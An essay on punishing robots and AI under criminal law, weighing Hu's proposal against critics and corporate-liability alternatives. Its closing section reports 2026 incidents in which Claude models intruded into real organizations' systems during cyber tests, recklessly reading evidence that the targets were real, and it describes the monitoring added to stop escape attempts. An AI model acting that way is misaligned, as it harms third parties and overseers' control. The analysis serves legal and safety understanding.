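Many people who justify punishment by its good effects still think courts should punish only those who deserve it. Without that limit, a judge could jail an innocent person to calm an angry crowd. Hu therefore has to show that a robot can deserve blame, even though the reasons for punishing it are censure and relief.

Hu applies List and Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible. Understanding is again the hardest condition for the robot doctor to meet, because the robot must be able to make normative judgments about its options. Even if it knows John's odds of survival, it may not understand why his refusal to die should count.

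Mulligan thinks that desert never gives us a reason to spare a robot punishment. Either the robot is as blameworthy as a human, or it is like a rock, to which the idea of desert doesn't apply. This argument works if the aim is to satisfy victims, but not if the aim is censure, because a judge who finds a rock guilty says something false, even though smashing the rock would do it no injustice. Hu's main argument therefore depends on robots really being able to do wrong, while Mulligan's does not.

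Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, deny that the robots of their time met this standard. They argue that a robot cannot see itself as a being with a past and a future, has no conscience, and cannot connect what people do to it with its earlier fault. Destroying a robot that has no will to live does not affect it as execution affects a person, though it may look like an execution to an onlooker. Whether a robot can be blamed matters a great deal under German law, because the constitution protects the principle that the state may punish only the blameworthy. They accept that if engineers gave robots a system of merits and demerits for their decisions, and robots could recognize some of their own actions as undesirable, attributing guilt to them would "no longer be out of the question".

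An AI system in 2026 can write a clear explanation of why a court would order its retraining after John's death, so the ability to state how a punishment relates to an offence no longer separates humans from machines. Gless and colleagues could reply that stating this connection is not the same as having a conscience. Their objection would then rest on self-awareness, which is much harder to test.

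The Gradient's essay proposes "machine guilt", which is meant to work without conscious feeling. It is an internal state in which a robot represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and which causes it to revise how it values its options. Criticism from people would trigger this state. The essay argues that a robot working among people will make mistakes that no programmer foresaw, so it has to learn from blame as humans do, but that it can do this without pain. With machine guilt, the robot doctor would treat the family's reproaches as evidence that it had given John's wishes too little weight.

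This is a plausible account of how a robot could respond to blame, and it supplies part of what Gless and colleagues say is missing. It does less to show that the robot deserves punishment. If reproach is enough to correct the robot, punishment would correct nothing further. A critic could also describe machine guilt as ordinary machine learning with complaints as the feedback.

In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) argue against looking for guilt inside the robot, since nobody can prove that humans have free will either. They argue that courts hold people responsible because society attributes freedom to them. In their view, criminal law serves to maintain people's expectations that others will follow its norms. People stop relying on a lift that breaks down, but after an assault they still insist that assault is wrong instead of coming to expect it. Punishment supports them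 through its symbolic force, so its effect on the offender is secondary. A robot could be guilty in this sense if people held it to norms as they hold one another, and if its offences could weaken those norms.

That would remove the objection that robots feel nothing, and it fits Hu's emphasis on censure. But Simmler and Markwalder did not think that the robots of 2018 had this social standing, and the low awareness ratings in Lima and colleagues' survey suggest that the public agreed. Simmler and Markwalder also argue that legislators cannot create this standing by giving robots a new legal status, because that status could at most follow from how people already treat robots. On their view, enacting Hu's criminal code would not by itself make the robot doctor guilty. People like John's family would first have to feel that the robot itself had betrayed him, and not just that the hospital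 had made a mistake in buying it.

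## What would punishing robots do to the people who make, train and own them?

Even if a sentence means nothing to the robot doctor, someone has to pay or do work because of it. Hu argues that this could give people who were not at fault a reason to help investigators find those who were, and give everyone with something to lose a reason to prevent the next offence. Hu claims only that punishing robots "might sometimes" have this value.

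### Finding the people at fault

Suppose one trainer taught the robot doctor, against the manufacturer's instructions, to count a dying patient's organs as a benefit. Investigators can't see this from the outside. The manufacturer holds the training records, and the trainer's colleagues have little reason to come forward. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the legal scholar Thomas Weigend writes that a company whose defective cars kill people is unlikely to give the police much help. According to Giannini's summary, Hu thinks sanctioning the robot would make people who were not at fault more inclined to cooperate.

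But naming the trainer saves the hospital's robot only if the court then treats the robot more leniently. The robot would still have broken the code even if the trainer were convicted, so the code would need to explicitly allow lighter punishment in return for cooperation. American prosecutors have offered companies similar leniency. In 2015 the US Department of Justice announced that a company would get no credit for cooperating unless it handed over all relevant facts about the individuals involved. Even without leniency, a hospital that lost its robot might want to know who was at fault so that it could sue them for the robot's value.

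The people with the best evidence may also risk the most by sharing it. A trainer who suspects that their own examples contributed to John's death could go to prison for speaking up, while staying silent puts only the hospital's robot at risk. The threat of a sanction could also discourage people from reporting offences at all. The hospital could record John's death as ordinary if nobody asked the robot for its reasons, since he was dying anyway. Hu's incentive therefore works best once an offence is public and an innocent owner has evidence against someone else.

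### Self-policing

Hu's second benefit resembles frankpledge, a system of group responsibility in medieval England. Most men over the age of twelve belonged to a tithing, often a group of about ten. If one member committed a crime, the others had to bring him to court or pay a fine, so they had good reason to watch one another. Hu expects that manufacturers, trainers and users would also watch one another, and add safeguards, if they all stood to lose when a court sanctioned a robot.

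The American legal scholar Daryl Levinson defended such arrangements in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), arguing that a group can often identify and control a wrongdoer more easily than the state can. That was plausible for a tithing, whose members lived close together. A hospital usually can't see how a manufacturer trained a robot's software. It can ask for test results or a contract that guarantees a refund of the price if a court bans the robot. A large hospital group might get both, but a family buying a household robot doesn't have that bargaining power.

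Insurance can weaken the incentive too. Suppose a safeguard would cost a manufacturer $100,000 and prevent $500,000 in fines. A manufacturer that paid its own fines would install it. If ten manufacturers shared all fines equally through a fund, the same manufacturer would save only $50,000, so it would lose money by installing the safeguard. The fund could restore the incentive by charging more to manufacturers with bad records or by inspecting robots before insuring them, though the insurer would then be doing much of the policing.

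A robot that is cheap to replace creates a similar problem. If a delivery robot costs $2,000, its owner can treat the occasional destruction as a business expense, and the manufacturer may even profit by selling the replacement. The sanctions most likely to influence a manufacturer also hurt the most bystanders. A ban on every copy of the robot doctor, for example, would put pressure on its manufacturer, but it would also take the robot away from every other hospital that uses it.

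### Is it enough to punish the humans?

Critics object that punishing a robot to influence people is redundant, because a court could punish those people directly. Gless and colleagues note that people who knowingly use a robot to harm others are already liable for an intentional crime. They add that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with humans can foresee that it might get out of control, so they could be charged with negligence in some of the other cases.

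The first of Hu's two replies is that the humans would be liable for something other than the robot's conduct. As Giannini explains, a manufacturer or trainer would be guilty of negligently or recklessly failing to prevent that conduct. A court that convicted the trainer would declare that the training was careless, but perhaps not that it was wrong to let John die. This reply is weaker than it looks, because criminal law can hold careless people responsible for a death. In England, a doctor whose gross negligence kills a patient is guilty of manslaughter, and few people would think that verdict was about the doctor's training.

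Hu's better reply is that sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault. A robot might learn its norms from many trainers, none of whom taught it anything seriously wrong. If 5,000 people each answered a few questions about which patient to treat first, a robot doctor could derive a principle from their answers that every one of them would reject. Or it might absorb a bias from society. If its trainers, like many of their neighbours, were all slightly too quick to give up on disabled patients, the robot could learn the pattern and apply it far more consistently than they did. It seems harsh to convict each trainer for a prejudice they had not noticed, even though the patients are seriously wronged.

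Hu cites the prosecution of the Bank of New England as an example of liability without a guilty individual. A customer had repeatedly used several smaller cheques to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so if one knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The jury could therefore convict the bank even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987.

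The robot doctor combines its trainers' lessons somewhat as the bank combined its employees' knowledge. But after its conviction, the bank could make its employees share information. The robot's 5,000 trainers may never have met, and only the manufacturer can check what the robot learned from their answers. The bank's case therefore supports convicting the manufacturer at least as strongly as convicting the robot. The same is true for the biased robot, because developers have known for years that AI systems absorb bias, and a manufacturer that didn't test for it would usually be negligent.

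Harm that nobody could have foreseen remains a problem, and it also concerns people who do not propose to punish robots. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the American legal scholar Ryan Calo discusses a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi in which a robot companion kills its owner, says it was retaliating for abuse, and asks for a lawyer. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold today's robots responsible. But courts look for intent in criminal cases and foreseeability in cases about civil wrongs, so a robot whose behavior nobody intended or foresaw might leave "a victim with no perpetrator".

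### Could a punishable robot protect its makers?

Some critics fear that punishing robots would help people escape blame. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that people could use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. A company could give its riskiest work to a robot that had legal duties but no money. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that granting AI systems legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

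Hu answers that these people would still be liable themselves. That settles the legal question, but prosecutors would also have to decide whom to pursue, and a robot that has explained its reasons in writing is easy to prosecute. Corporate cases give reason for concern: Brandon Garrett, who studies them, found that when American prosecutors settled with a company through a deferred or non-prosecution agreement from 2001 to 2014, they charged individuals in only about a third of cases. This shows that keeping people legally liable doesn't guarantee that prosecutors will charge them, though it doesn't prove that the companies shielded anyone, since some cases may have had no guilty individual.

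Refusing to recognize wrongdoing by robots can also protect companies. Weigend, following Diamantis, warns that if a company is criminally liable for offences by its employees but not by its robots, it might replace the employees with robots partly to escape liability.

Calo has raised the related worry that people might be more inclined to think of robots as human if the law recognized them as legal persons. Patients, for example, might trust the robot doctor as they would trust someone who cared about them. Giannini notes that Hu dismisses this worry quite quickly, on the ground that it does not outweigh the benefits of holding smart robots liable. Hu may be right, but the comparison is closer than Hu suggests, because the benefits described above depend heavily on who pays and who can see what.

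Legislators have mostly moved away from legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament raised the idea of an "electronic person" in 2017, but, as Weigend recounts, the European Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act, which relied on regulating certain systems and holding manufacturers and users responsible. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Either state would probably have to change its law before it could put a robot on trial. Michigan took a narrower approach in 2016, deeming an automated driving system to be the driver under traffic law. Weigend reports one commentator's view that the manufacturer should be liable when a failure in such a system causes a crime, so a company may still be held liable even where the law treats software as the driver.

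An AI system could also get much of what personhood would provide by controlling a company. Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, has argued that some state laws already allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members. If Bayern is right, a court could fine such a company under existing law without deciding whether the software was a person.

### Two alternatives

Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI would be coherent but that its drawbacks would be too great. Their paper, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, begins with Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project. The program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace, where it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

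The artists had sent that program to a market known for drugs, so it was easy to say who was behind the purchase. Abbott and Sarch imagine a program that buys necessities for college dormitories. It learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that "necessities" can be understood more broadly, and one day it buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call such cases "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine does what would be a crime for a human and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

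They think that punishing the AI in these cases could also deter future harm, but they weigh the benefits against four possible drawbacks: conceptual confusion, expressive costs, spillover and "rights creep". Spillover is the burden on innocent people, such as the robot doctor's patients. Rights creep is the risk that giving AI systems a duty not to commit crimes will lead to claims that they have rights too. The size of that risk is hard to judge, but American courts have already extended free speech and other constitutional protections to companies.

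Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, combined with wider civil liability. One option is to designate a responsible person for an AI system before anything goes wrong. John's family would then know at once whom to sue, and the responsible person would have a direct reason to monitor the robot. This achieves most of what Hu wants from self-policing, without relying on the robot's loss being passed on to the right human. It works less well as criminal law, because the responsible person could be punished for harm they could not have prevented, which is a good reason to make the liability civil in such cases.

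Weigend would instead extend corporate criminal liability to harm caused by robots. A company would be liable only if it controlled the robot and benefited from its work. Diamantis, on whom Weigend draws, defines control as the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or shut it down. Weigend adds that the company must have been at least negligent, for example by training the robot badly or letting it go on teaching itself without monitoring. Prosecutors would use this form of liability only if they could not trace the harm to a particular person, for instance because several causes had combined or because even experts could not explain the malfunction.

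The robot doctor's manufacturer would probably qualify for liability because it designed the algorithms, can update them and profits from selling them. A court would then ask whether reasonable testing would have revealed how the robot treats dying patients with usable organs. The hospital can switch the robot off and benefits from its work, so it could also be liable if it ignored warning signs. Weigend leaves legislators to decide which of several companies should be held liable, and they would need a clear rule, or each company would blame the others.

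Weigend's proposal handles Hu's many trainers well, because the prosecution would not have to prove that any of them was guilty. But it deliberately allows for nobody to be convicted if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution and the robot still did something terrible. Weigend thinks that strict criminal liability would discourage useful robots, and that society might accept some of their risks and compensate victims through insurance. Hu would object that an insurance payment does not condemn what happened to John. So the disagreement is about how often careful companies will produce robots that do serious wrong, and how much a conviction would add when they do.

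### The Claude incidents of 2026

These positions can be applied to a series of real incidents in 2026. In July, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that versions of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

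Anthropic came forward, so nobody had to identify a culprit. It explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, and four days later it notified the affected organizations and its partner, Irregular. The two organizations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed, but it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

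Anthropic described further changes a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had added automatic monitoring that stops a test when a model tries to get out of its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It also asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including isolated environments and live monitoring. This is the kind of mutual policing Hu hopes for, with one company setting conditions for another, and it happened without a sanction on any model.

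A company that feared a court would ban its best model might have installed live monitoring earlier, and Anthropic acknowledged that such monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But the threat of a ban on Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, would also have given Anthropic a strong commercial reason not to search its old records. The first victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so without that search the offences might never have come to light.

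The incidents also show how hard it can be to say which humans were at fault. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. That explanation suggested that whoever set up the tests was at fault. In September *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the explanation. Anthropic now judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence that the targets were real in a biased way. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The new account suggested that the way Anthropic trained the models was at least partly at fault, though the company could not find a single root cause. A court that relied on a robot's own explanation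 to identify the humans at fault could easily have started with the wrong ones.

Existing criminal law fits the incidents awkwardly. The main American statute on computer intrusion requires intentional access without authorization, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. So the humans may have lacked the necessary intent, and the model might have had its own defence if a court had been able to try it. Weigend's approach fits the incidents better. Anthropic controlled the models and benefited from the tests, and it has said that several precautions, by it or its partner, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A court could decide whether omitting those precautions was negligent without having to determine what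 Claude intended.

Anthropic built a simulated test based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain the improvement. That rate is still alarming, but engineers would not learn how to reduce it from a conviction.

Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's investigators can read transcripts and question employees, whom the company allows to share confidential information. Hu wants the threat of punishing the robot to make people with inside knowledge talk, but Anthropic's employees can talk to METR without that threat. However, METR has this access because Anthropic signed an agreement, and a company with more to hide could refuse.
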